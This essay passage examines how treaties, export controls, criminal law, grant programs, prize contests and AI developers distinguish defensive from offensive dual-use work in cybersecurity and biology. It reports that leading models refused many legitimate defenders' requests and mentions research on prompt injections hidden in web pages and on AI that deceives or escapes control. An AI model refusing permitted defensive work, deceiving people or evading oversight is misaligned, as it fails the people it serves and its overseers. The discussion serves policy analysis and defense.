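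Quantity is a less useful test in biology than in chemistry, because germs multiply. A single bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle have about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) descendants after a day. The size of a small stock is therefore a poor guide to how much its owner could produce within a week.

In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and visits to the biological weapons treaty. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley said that only a limited number of recognizable plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, so an undeclared plant would look suspicious. But he said almost any sizable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. If a country declares a tenth of its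 relevant facilities and inspectors visit a tenth of those each year, a facility chosen at random has a 1% chance of a visit that year. A facility hiding a weapons program has an even lower chance, because its owners will try to keep it off the list.

Mahley also argued that the agreement would harm biodefense. Full declarations would reveal a country's weak points, while exemptions for sensitive work would let a country hide a weapons program. The dilemma is real, but the United States also had an interest in raising it, since it had the most extensive biodefense program that any participant had described. Six weeks later, The New York Times reported that American biodefense had included secret projects, one of which built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said they needed to understand the threat. That may well be true, but a country planning to use such a bomb would have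 said the same, and other governments could not check.

In a December 2026 message to members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Verification is one of seven topics for a working group that reports to a review conference in 2027. The group had only five days of negotiation left after its August session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

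### A technical description with exemptions

Export officials usually want a more definite criterion than purpose. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries now coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its lists in 2013. The term means, roughly, software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections to take or change data, or to make a program follow an outsider's instructions. The controls applied to products "specially designed or modified" to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. Governments mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive regimes.

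The new controls did affect some sellers of offensive tools. Just Security reported that VUPEN, which sold ways to exploit unknown software flaws, announced it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries.

However, the definition described what code does, and defensive code often does the same things. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts that security companies, including Symantec and FireEye, objected when the US Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015 to apply the controls. The definition seemed to cover their protective products, which "hook" into a computer and modify its code. The controls on technology would also have covered proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show a flaw is real. Sending a manufacturer a working demonstration is the clearest way to report a flaw, but a researcher in Texas might have needed an export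 license to send one to a router manufacturer in Taiwan, and attackers could have used the flaw in the meantime. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) gives Metasploit, a common penetration testing tool, as another example of what might have needed a license.

After many critical comments, the Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the United States returned to its partners to renegotiate the text. A member of the American group wrote in The Hill that they wanted to prevent unintended consequences, especially any that would disrupt the internet's defenses. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response." They also narrowed the part about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control." Katie Moussouris, a security researcher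 who had joined the negotiations, told CyberScoop that researchers doing such work would no longer have to worry about needing a license to share their tools abroad.

The exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure, for example, covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. A researcher can send a program that demonstrates a router flaw to the router's manufacturer under this exemption, but may need a license to sell the same program to a spyware company. Negotiators started with a technical description and added purpose because the description alone couldn't distinguish these cases.

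The United States published its own rule in 2021, eight years after the original controls, and the rule took effect in 2022. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* calls the controls complex because they restrict exports for malicious purposes and to certain governments but broadly authorize legitimate security work. A company can send most controlled items to most countries without a license unless it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without the owner's authorization.

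The rule is better for defenders than the 2015 proposal, but they need help to follow it. The Commerce Department export bureau's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) has to explain even what counts as a "cybersecurity item." A large security company can hire a lawyer to answer such questions, but a student who finds a flaw may decide it is safer not to report it.

### What the maker or user intends

Criminal law can focus on the person instead of the product. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, requires members to outlaw making, selling or distributing certain hacking tools. The offense covers a device or program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" crimes such as illegal access to a computer, and the person must act intentionally and "without right."

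The word "primarily" was a compromise between covering only tools made exclusively for crime and covering every tool that could serve a crime. Under the narrower rule, prosecutors would almost never have been able to prove a case, since nearly any hacking tool has some legitimate use. The broader rule would have made most network administrators criminals. Article 6 also imposes no liability where the purpose is not criminal, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system."

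Germany's version, Section 202c of its criminal code, leaves out that reassurance for security testers. It took effect in 2007 and punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. Some researchers took their tools offline, and a computer magazine tested the law by filing a complaint against the government's security agency, which had directed readers to a password-cracking program. Prosecutors declined to pursue the complaint.

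In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected three complaints against section 202c, including one from the head of a security company, because it found that the law did not apply to what the complainants were doing. The court held that the law doesn't cover a program merely because criminals could use it. Somebody must have written or modified the program with criminal intent, and there must be outward evidence of that intent, for example in its design or advertising. Even a tester who works with real malware is not preparing a crime if the system's owner has agreed to the test.

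The ruling gave testers most of the protection Article 6 would have given them, but two years late. In practice, it makes written consent a tester's best protection. Consent is easy to get for a contractor, who signs an agreement anyway, but harder for a volunteer who notices a flaw in a stranger's product. Dishonest toolmakers can respond by labeling their product "for educational use only" and leaving buyers to work out how to misuse it.

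### Lawful uses and encouragement

American copyright law offers a useful analogy because it addresses whether toolmakers are liable when their customers break the law. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios argued that Sony was responsible for copying by people who used its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It found that recording a program to watch later was usually lawful, and that selling a product does not make the seller liable for buyers' infringement if the product is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

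This test protects useful technology very well, but it would also clear nearly every AI application, including most penetration-testing tools that criminals buy, because almost all AI applications have substantial lawful uses.

The court added a second test in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and another company distributed free file-sharing software, and the studios presented evidence that almost 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. The companies had sought out former users of Napster, a service that courts had stopped from helping people share music illegally. They had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising income rose as people used the software more. The court held unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and customers then infringe. It didn't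 overturn the Sony rule, and it noted that failing to install filters would not be enough by itself to make a company liable.

The justices disagreed about whether Grokster would have passed the older test of "substantial" lawful use. Justice Breyer thought it would, because roughly 10% of its files were lawful, similar to the 9% or so of Betamax recording that copyright owners had authorized. Justice Ginsburg thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak to settle the matter. There is evidently no agreed threshold for "substantial", even for a harm that is easy to count.

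Copyright law is a poor guide to how much misuse of AI to tolerate. If 99% of a tool's million uses are lawful, the other 10,000 may cost film studios some revenue, which a court can order someone to repay. But if the tool designs viruses, even one harmful use could be too many. The inducement test carries over better, since a company that advertises its AI to fraudsters has shown that it intends the AI to be used for fraud. However, the test catches only companies that leave such evidence, and a careful seller will avoid leaving any.

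### Listed experiments and outcomes

Biology also has rules that depend on what an experiment may produce. In 2012 the American government adopted a policy for federally funded work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Whatever the scientists' intentions, it called for extra review if they could reasonably expect one of seven kinds of result, such as making a germ spread more easily, resist drugs or evade a vaccine.

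That approach makes sense for accidents, since well-meaning people have them too, but it puts much of the burden on defenders. People who want to know whether a vaccine will keep working have to study how viruses evade it, so their work falls under the list more often than almost anyone else's. A 2017 framework for the most dangerous pathogens eased this burden by exempting surveillance and vaccine production, including the creation of fast-growing strains for vaccines.

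A broader policy followed in May 2024. It covered more agents, expanded the list of outcomes to nine and set stricter review for work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. It also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee purely computational work, including models that could help design such a pathogen. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. The order defined this as work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, most of them familiar from the 2012 list. The deadline passed in September 2025, and there was still no replacement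 at the start of 2026. The seven outcomes were fairly clear, but scientists still had to guess which consequences an official would consider significant, and that judgment determined whether some defensive work could be funded.

Listing outcomes leaves two other gaps. The American policies mainly bind people who accept federal money, so a privately funded laboratory may face no review. Also, a reviewer who sees only the proposal will miss a dangerous result that nobody expected, so the policies call for researchers to keep watching for one as the work proceeds.

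### Comparing the rules

| What the rule depends on | Clarity | How people can evade it | Burden on defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent character | Poor; countries chose cutoffs that suited them | Stay just below the limit, or convert a civilian product | Heavy for a country that relies on the banned weapon |
| Purpose and quantity | Good in extreme cases | Claim a peaceful purpose, especially in biology | Light, but inspections would add to it |
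| Technical description with exemptions | Good for specialists, poor for everyone else | Redesign the product | Heavy until the exemptions, then mostly paperwork |
| Intent of the maker or user | Depends on the evidence | Add a disclaimer and say nothing incriminating | Light with written consent, uncertain without it |
| Lawful use and inducement | "Substantial" has no number; open encouragement is clear | Market the product carefully | Very light |
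| Listed outcomes | Clear list, uncertain predictions | Use private money | Heavy for people who study vaccines and drug resistance |

Rules about objects have been the easiest to get around, although they looked the most definite. Rules about purpose are much harder to evade in principle, but enforcing them requires evidence that may not be available. The more successful rules combine the two approaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention considers both purpose and quantity, which inspectors can measure, and the American export rule combines a technical description with whether the system's owner has given authorization.

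Authorization is the most useful of these ideas for cybersecurity. It separates the school's contractor from the gang that extorts schools, and an honest tester can document it before starting work. It has no good equivalent in biology, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a virus might infect.

### AI services and open models

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can observe how people use it, which makes a version of the general purpose criterion practical. The company can use the number of targets as evidence of purpose, much as tonnage is used under the chemical treaty. A customer who tests three networks and supplies each owner's written consent is probably a contractor, but one who probes 4,000 networks overnight probably isn't, whatever they wrote on the registration form. The company can also cut off a customer who lied about having consent.

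The Sony decision also seems to fit a service less well than a product. One reason the court gave for excusing Sony was that its only contact with most buyers came when it sold them the machine. An AI provider handles every request its customers send, so it has a weaker case for saying that their conduct is beyond its control.

Observing a request still doesn't reveal its purpose. A request to explain how a virus evades a vaccine could come from a vaccine designer or from somebody planning an attack, and reading more of their conversations would raise the problems of surveillance again. Criteria based on purpose and quantity therefore work better for network scanning, where the number of targets is informative, than for questions about biology, where one good answer may be enough for an attack.

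The developer of an open model is in Sony's position and can't count users' targets or check for consent. Exemptions such as those for vulnerability disclosure don't help either, because they depend on who receives the technology, and anyone can receive an open model. Export controls are the least applicable. The Wassenaar lists do not cover software "in the public domain," meaning software that anyone may pass on freely. A January 2025 US rule on exporting the trained parameters of advanced AI models also excluded openly published ones, and the government announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

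Laws about intent still work for open models, though mostly after the fact. Prosecutors can charge a person who uses one to break into a hospital's computers. Both Article 6 and the reasoning in *Grokster* would count against a developer who trains a model to write ransomware and advertises it to criminals. Neither rule would do much to restrain a developer who releases a powerful general model with good intentions.

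A list of dangerous outcomes is the most useful precedent for such a developer, as long as somebody checks the model against the list before the decision to release it is final. The check has to allow for further training, which can restore some of what a developer left out, as it did with Evo 2. The experts in 1932 asked how many hours or months it would take to make a fortress gun mobile, and a regulator could similarly ask how long it would take to restore a missing ability.

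## How do grantmakers and challenge programs decide what counts as defensive?

A grantmaker with doubts about a project can turn it down without proving that it is offensive, whereas German prosecutors need outward evidence of a toolmaker's criminal intent. Funders can therefore use criteria that would be too vague for a statute. The judgment is no easier, though, because the funder usually has to assess a tool that nobody has built yet.

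### Turning away offensive projects

When OpenAI launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023, it applied a simple rule and would not consider "offensive-security projects". It strongly preferred practical uses of AI in defensive cybersecurity. One project it suggested was helping developers move old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors. OpenAI offered $1 million in increments of $10,000, as cash or as credit for using its models.

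OpenAI's current *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* keeps the exclusion. Applicants have up to 3,000 words to explain who will do the work, why it matters, which AI models they need and what they could achieve with different amounts of money. OpenAI prioritizes projects with a clear plan for sharing their results and decides at its sole discretion.

The exclusion's main advantage is that reviewers can apply it in almost no time. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* reported more than 600 applications, and the number later reached the thousands. The original fund could pay for at most a hundred of the smallest grants.

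OpenAI's application page excludes "offensive-security" projects but doesn't define the term. The security industry commonly uses it for penetration testing, which is defensive when a school hires a contractor to do it. Read literally, the rule would exclude that contractor, while a tool that finds flaws in anybody's software might be accepted if the applicant describes it as automated code review. Some plainly defensive research also involves attacks. A team that wants to protect AI assistants from malicious instructions hidden in web pages has to write such instructions to test its defense.

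A reviewer could handle these cases better by asking what the team will hand over and to whom. The team protecting AI assistants might publish its defense and share the working attacks only with companies that need to fix their products. OpenAI's preference for wide sharing conflicts with that arrangement unless reviewers make exceptions.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* allow recipients to spend a grant only on the approved project and related activities, and bar them from selling or transferring their credits. These rules control how the grant is spent, but not what other people do with the finished tool. The exclusion is therefore a useful first filter but a weak definition of defensive work. Grants have also become a small part of what the company offers defenders. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion, a thousand times the original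 fund, mostly as subsidized access to models, training and support.

### Choosing the threat first

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, starts by identifying threats. In March 2026 it put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of its AI resilience program, and by June it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas for the first grants: engineered pandemics, attacks on critical computer systems, AI models that deceive people or escape their control, and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation chose areas where the risks are large and near-term and money could make a difference immediately.

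Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safer because people added hydrants, building codes and circuit breakers. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, quotes him as saying, "There is no way to align fire." The comparison suits accidents better than attacks, because attackers can look for gaps in the safeguards.

Naming a threat shows applicants where the foundation wants help, but it doesn't separate projects that reduce the threat from those that might add to it. Biosecurity work, for example, includes both air filters and AI models that predict how viruses will evade vaccines. Two narrower preferences in Zaremba's essay do more to separate them. In biosecurity, the foundation will prioritize measures that work without knowing which germ is spreading, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. Developing these requires little or no research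 on making germs more dangerous. In cybersecurity, it expects to concentrate on important organizations that can't afford their own AI defenses. This fits the favors-the-many criterion and increases the counterfactual effect, because a large bank would probably have bought the protection anyway.

The first grants in the fourth area are meant for independent research on how AI affects young people, including where it helps them. That research could be very beneficial, but the area doesn't really concern defense, so a funder looking for protection against attackers should not count it.

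The AI Safety Fund, run by an association of leading AI developers, also organizes its grants by topic. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content, then gave 11 recipients more than $5 million in total. One grant went to the California Institute of Technology for BioSentinel, an AI system to detect biological threats made from proteins that mimic others. BioSentinel fits the biosecurity topic, but it could have the same weakness as a public deepfake detector, so whether it is defensive depends on who can use it.

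### A grant with targets

One recipient of the OpenAI Foundation's money has published what it promised in return. SecureBio, a nonprofit, looks for new diseases in wastewater and nasal swabs by metagenomic sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material is in a sample without a list of germs to look for. That matters for defense because someone could engineer a germ to match nothing on a list. The foundation gave it $17.2 million to do the following within a year:

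- cut the time from collecting a sample to having a usable result from fourteen days to three
- raise its average output to 80 billion pairs of genetic readings a week
- collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

Anyone with access to the records can check whether these targets are met. Meeting the first would make a large difference, because an outbreak that doubles every four days grows almost sevenfold in the eleven days saved. The plan is also fairly believable, because most of the improvement should come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better use of computers, not from new science.

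SecureBio will also test whether its methods systematically miss any class of virus, and it will pay outside consultants to look for gaps that an attacker might exploit. Few grants include a search for such gaps, even though a detector that performs very well on natural outbreaks can still miss a virus designed to evade it.

The targets measure what SecureBio produces, but the protection depends on what health officials do with a warning. SecureBio itself says detection is worthwhile only if it comes early enough to trigger an effective response. A funder could add a target for the response, such as how long a city takes to act on a simulated alert.

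SecureBio also has a conflict of interest, because it evaluates AI models for biological risks, including OpenAI's. The grant can be used only for detection and places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio can publish. The evaluators have their own leaders and budget. These precautions are sensible, but the hope of another grant could still lead evaluators to judge OpenAI's models less harshly, even if no one asks them to.

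SecureBio itself announced the grant. On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's June essay as its latest news on AI resilience. If the foundation published a list of recipients with a sentence on why it chose each one, outsiders could see how it applies its preferences when a project is hard to classify.

### Asking what happens if the project succeeds

Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software and other public goods, has proposed a more thorough review. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Gitcoin co-founder Owocki (2026) complained that nobody had separated the projects that live up to their defensive claims from "acceleration wearing a defensive mask." Owocki wants a map of d/acc with two sentences on each project, explaining which offense it defends against and how the defense works. Reviewers would then examine three things.

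- **Product.** Is the technical approach sound, and can this team deliver it?
- **Theory of change,** meaning the chain of causes from the product to its effect. If the product works, will it be defensive, and can it resist being turned to offense?
- **Viability.** Will sales, donations or a mixture keep it going? A defense with a single funder is fragile.

Asking about a project's theory of change is better than asking about its category or threat area because reviewers have to consider what would happen if the project succeeded. Funders naturally worry about failure, which for a flaw-finding tool would waste only the grant. A very good flaw-finding tool could help every gang that downloads it find weaknesses to attack. The update-testing tool for clinics carries less of this risk. If it succeeds, clinics install fixes sooner, and an attacker who steals a copy learns mainly whether an update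 will crash a clinic's computers.

Owocki doesn't apply the question consistently. The essay warns that a deepfake detector could help people make better deepfakes, but a few paragraphs later it calls anti-deepfake technology "legitimately defensive" and describes using AI against itself as the strongest form of defense. By Owocki's own standard, the detector's developers should first have to explain what they will do about people who use it to improve their deepfakes.

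The proposal leaves out much of what a grant committee would need, including a budget, a scoring scheme and a rule for handling disagreements between reviewers. It is also partly a sales pitch. Owocki thinks the Ethereum community should be the main funder because success for d/acc would make Ethereum more valuable, and he describes the entity that should coordinate the work in terms that fit Gitcoin. The question about success is still just as useful to other funders.

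### Conditions on release and revenue

Some funders set conditions on projects instead of predicting their effects. Balvi requires its projects to be open source. This is easy to enforce, since anyone can see whether a vaccine design is public, but it doesn't show that the design is defensive. The condition can still act as a safety screen if reviewers take it seriously, because a fund that supports only open projects has to refuse anything too dangerous to publish. Reviewers have to make that decision before they award the grant. Otherwise, a team could discover halfway through that its results would help attackers, and have to choose between breaking its contract and publishing them.

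Venture investors also require a product that somebody will eventually pay for. Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start companies, has run a program called def/acc for founders who want to build defensive technology. Investors can give a good defense far more money than a typical grant, and Owocki thinks an anti-deepfake company could be worth billions of dollars.

Revenue shows that customers value a product, but it is weak evidence that attacks have become less likely or less damaging, because frightened customers may buy products that do very little. It also steers companies toward customers with money, and many of the schools and clinics most exposed to ransomware have little to spend. Owocki expects local energy, food production and mutual aid networks to be hard to finance with venture capital because they take so long to develop. Venture capital is a reasonable way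 to fund a defense that banks want to buy, but a program that relied on it alone would leave out much of the work that the favors-the-many criterion is meant to support.

### Scoring repairs above break-ins

The AI Cyber Challenge was a prize competition for cyber defense. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran it with a health research agency from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help, and seven reached the final. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, teams attacked one another's programs as well as defending their own. For the AI Cyber Challenge, the organizers dropped these attacks and gave the most points for repairs.

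Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the rules, the finalists' code and the contest's records. Organizers planted flaws in copies of real programs, including Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic, and systemd, which manages many Linux computers. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that a language model couldn't just recall the answer from its training data. The systems could submit four things:

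| Submission | Points | Use to the people who maintain the program |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 to 6 | Removes the flaw and keeps the program working |
| Proof of a flaw | 1 to 2 | Gives an input that makes the program crash or misbehave |
| Verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 | Shows whether the reported flaw is real |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Links the findings about one flaw; a wrong link loses points |

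Submissions earned full points if made immediately and half if made at the last minute. Even a last-minute patch earned 3 points, more than the 2 for an immediate proof of a flaw. Four immediate patches would earn 24 points, compared with 20 for ten immediate proofs. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second, also noted that speed and accuracy counted along with finding, proving and patching flaws.

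A patch might block one known input but leave the flaw open to a slightly different input, so the organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw that the system itself had proved, which put systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them at a disadvantage. The organizers removed that requirement for the final, so the scoring better matched what they wanted from a defender.

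The organizers were more lenient about mistakes. Inaccurate submissions reduced a system's total for a challenge by almost nothing at 90% accuracy, by 6% at 50% and by 13% at 40%. These figures fit a penalty of (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. The organizers wanted to discourage spam without discouraging experiments, which was reasonable in a contest. The same leniency would work badly for a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings. If each patch takes an hour to check and half of them are wrong, the volunteer spends two hours for every good patch and may stop reading patches.

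### What the contest found

In the final, which ran for about 143 hours, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They had found 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA describes the 43 as 68% of the flaws the teams identified, but they are 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those identified. Press reports from the time, such as CyberScoop's, give 77% found and 61% patched because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.

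These totals combine seven systems, so a user who runs only one should expect less. They are also more than a year old, and AI has become much better at programming since.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of the 12 in Java code and for none of the six in C. DARPA reports that success rates on planted flaws were similar in the two languages. If the real C flaws had been as easy to patch as the planted ones that teams found, with an independent 80% chance each, the chance of failing on all six would be about 1 in 16,000. Six flaws are a small sample, but the planted ones were evidently an imperfect substitute for real ones. The maintainers of one of the C programs had meanwhile found and fixed its flaw themselves, so its discovery in the contest made little or no difference.

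DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison overstates the AI systems' cost advantage because one flaw can count as several tasks for each of the seven teams. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle as a task. It also reports that the final round used $359,000 of computing and language models, including $82,000 for the language models. Dividing the total by the 54 distinct flaws that received a patch, 43 planted and 11 real, gives roughly $6,600 each. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, and running one system instead of seven would cost less. But the figure excludes the two years of development that the prizes helped pay for, and the top three teams alone won $8.5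 million.

Four of the seven systems became open source on the day of the announcement, and DARPA said the others would follow within weeks. It also added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated the technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure, which was wise because releasing a program doesn't ensure that anyone will use it.

The release is harder to classify than the contest. An attacker who downloads one of these systems can use the part that finds and proves flaws and ignore the part that writes patches. The contest's three-to-one scoring no longer has any effect. The release helps defenders only if maintainers run the system on their programs before attackers do and users then install the fixes. The contest measured neither. It timed systems only until they submitted a patch, which took 45 minutes on average, and most of the patch lag comes after that.

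A later challenge could pay part of the prize only when a program's maintainers accept a patch, and another part when, say, half of the program's users have installed it. Teams would object that they don't control the users, but they could write patches that are easier to test and less likely to interrupt a service, which is the kind of effort a defensive prize should encourage.

### Why a popular vote misses harm

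Contest organizers can plant flaws and count the repairs, but nobody can plant a hundred pandemics to see which air filter works best. Some funders therefore let a crowd decide. Gitcoin is best known for quadratic funding, a method that Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018. People donate to projects they like, and a sponsor adds money according to how many people gave as well as how much. If the donations to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project should receive this total:

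(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

A project with a hundred donors who each give $1 is due $10,000, while a project with one donor who gives $100 is due only that $100. If the sponsor can't afford to add the full amounts, it scales them down. The method favors projects that help many people a little, which individual donors tend to neglect, and it keeps a single rich donor from directing the sponsor's money. It also gives people a reason to open many accounts and pose as many donors.

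Quadratic funding has a basic flaw as a way to judge defensive technology because people can't donate a negative amount to oppose a project. Suppose a hundred security professionals each give $1 to an open tool that turns newly published patches into working attacks, which they want for testing their own networks. A thousand school administrators expect gangs to use the tool against them, but they can only withhold their money. The formula gives the project $10,000 whether the administrators oppose it or have never heard of it.

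One remedy is to let people pay to vote against a project, and to subtract the square roots of their payments from the sum before squaring it. If 40 administrators each put $1 against the tool, its total falls to (100 − 40)², or $3,600. Gitcoin tried negative contributions in a 2020 round and soon abandoned them. Such votes are unpleasant for a small team to receive, and rivals can use them to hurt each other for little money. They are also a poor way to detect the worst harms, because the people a dangerous tool would endanger often don't know it exists. A sponsor that uses quadratic funding for defensive projects should have someone check the projects before voting starts.

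### Comparing two projects at a time

Deep funding, which Buterin proposed in late 2024, has human jurors compare two software projects and say which contributed more to a third that depends on both, and by how much. This is easier than saying what fraction of a $1 million fund each of a hundred projects deserves, which hardly anyone can do. A hundred projects make 4,950 pairs, too many for a jury, so people submit AI models or other programs that propose a share for every project. Jurors judge a random sample of pairs, and the proposals that best match their judgments determine how the money is divided.

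The comparisons won't agree perfectly. Say that jurors consider project A three times as valuable as B, B twice as valuable as C, and A four times as valuable as C. The first two judgments imply that A is worth six times as much as C, not four. One way to settle this is to give each project a score *x*, equal to the logarithm of its value, and choose the scores that minimize the sum of

(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ − log *r*ᵢⱼ)²

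over all the pairs that jurors have judged, where *r*ᵢⱼ is how many times as valuable as project *j* they consider project *i*. Here the best compromise makes A about 4.6 times as valuable as C, and B about 1.7 times. A would receive 62% of the money, B 24% and C 14%.

Pairwise judgments are an improvement when the aim is to divide credit among useful projects, but they don't screen out harmful ones, because they measure only relative value. If A, B and C were all excellent tools for breaking into hospitals, jurors could compare them just as easily, and the formula would still distribute the whole fund.

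A grantmaker could instead ask jurors which of two projects would do more damage in a criminal's hands. Their answers would rank the most worrying proposals first for closer review, but wouldn't show where to start rejecting proposals. To set that cutoff, the grantmaker would need to compare at least one proposal with something outside the list, such as a tool that criminals can already download for free.

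## How do AI developers and governments decide who gets access?

AI developers can seldom tell from a request what the user will do with the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) pointed out that "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from somebody who wants to break in. Training models to refuse suspicious requests therefore also turns away defenders. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

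Developers have responded by judging the user and the stated use as well as the technology. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) describes a push to tie access to verification instead of relying only on restrictions that apply to everyone. This approach, called differential access, gives defenders earlier, wider or stronger access to an AI capability than others get. In the ten-flaw model, better flaw-finding reduced the danger when only defenders had it and increased the danger when only attackers did. An access scheme that fails to separate the two groups could therefore increase the danger.

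### Three levels of access

A June 2025 framework for developers of models with cyber skills distinguishes three approaches to access and recommends stricter ones as the capabilities become more dangerous.

| Approach | When to use it | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The risk is low, or open models can already do the same | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers get it too |
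| Manage access | The risk is medium, or somewhat higher | Defenders who pass identity checks | Hard to run, and fewer defenders benefit |
| Deny by default | The model could give its user the offensive power of a nation-state | A few closely vetted defenders, or in the extreme only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

Even the strictest approach should leave some defenders with access. Attackers may steal or build a similar model, or download an open one, and defenders without access would have no experience with anything like it.

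Under the framework, developers also grade defenders on how securely they can use a capability and how much other people depend on them. These grades can conflict, as when a rural water utility is critical but may have nobody who could keep a powerful hacking model secure. One solution is to give the utility the model's results without access to the model. In the framework's most restrictive example, a government or another operator runs the model and simulates attacks on organizations that can't use it themselves.

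OpenAI has adopted a milder version of this idea. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how approved security firms and consultancies use the models on their customers' behalf, without giving those customers access. This would suit the water utility if it can afford to hire one of these firms.

### Spread it or withhold it?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats access as a national security problem. It proposes spreading technology widely if it favors defense, and withholding it if it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. It calls on states to keep terrorists from getting AI that could help them make bioweapons, much as states already restrict the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons.

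Applying the rule to some of the applications discussed so far shows where it runs out:

| Application | Whom it favors | Worst plausible result | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that tests software updates for clinics | Defenders | A crashed computer | Spread it |
| Model that designs pandemic viruses | Attackers | A pandemic | Withhold it |
| Program that writes fake bank emails | Attackers, unless a bank uses it for training | Widespread fraud | No clear answer |
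| Tool that finds software flaws | Depends on both sides' skill and on patch lag | A long power failure | No clear answer |
| Model that predicts how viruses evade vaccines | Depends on the user | A pandemic | No clear answer |

The email program favors attackers but would not cause a catastrophe, so neither half of the rule covers it. Whether the virus model and the flaw-finding tool favor attackers or defenders depends on who will have them. A cautious developer could withhold any application with a catastrophic worst case until somebody shows that it favors defense. That seems right for the virus model, but withholding the flaw-finding tool would leave the flaws unfixed, and whoever builds a similar tool next could exploit them.

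Managed access lets a developer change whether a tool favors attackers or defenders by choosing who can use it. It works only if the developer checks applicants well. Hendrycks and colleagues describe training AI to refuse harmful requests as a well-defined technical task, but they class checking customers' information as a "wicked problem," meaning one that is open-ended and never fully solved.

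### Who gets in

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders. In April, OpenAI planned to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, admission to the program depends on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." Individuals must be at least 18 and need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Organizations may have to describe their security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI doesn't offer the program in every region.

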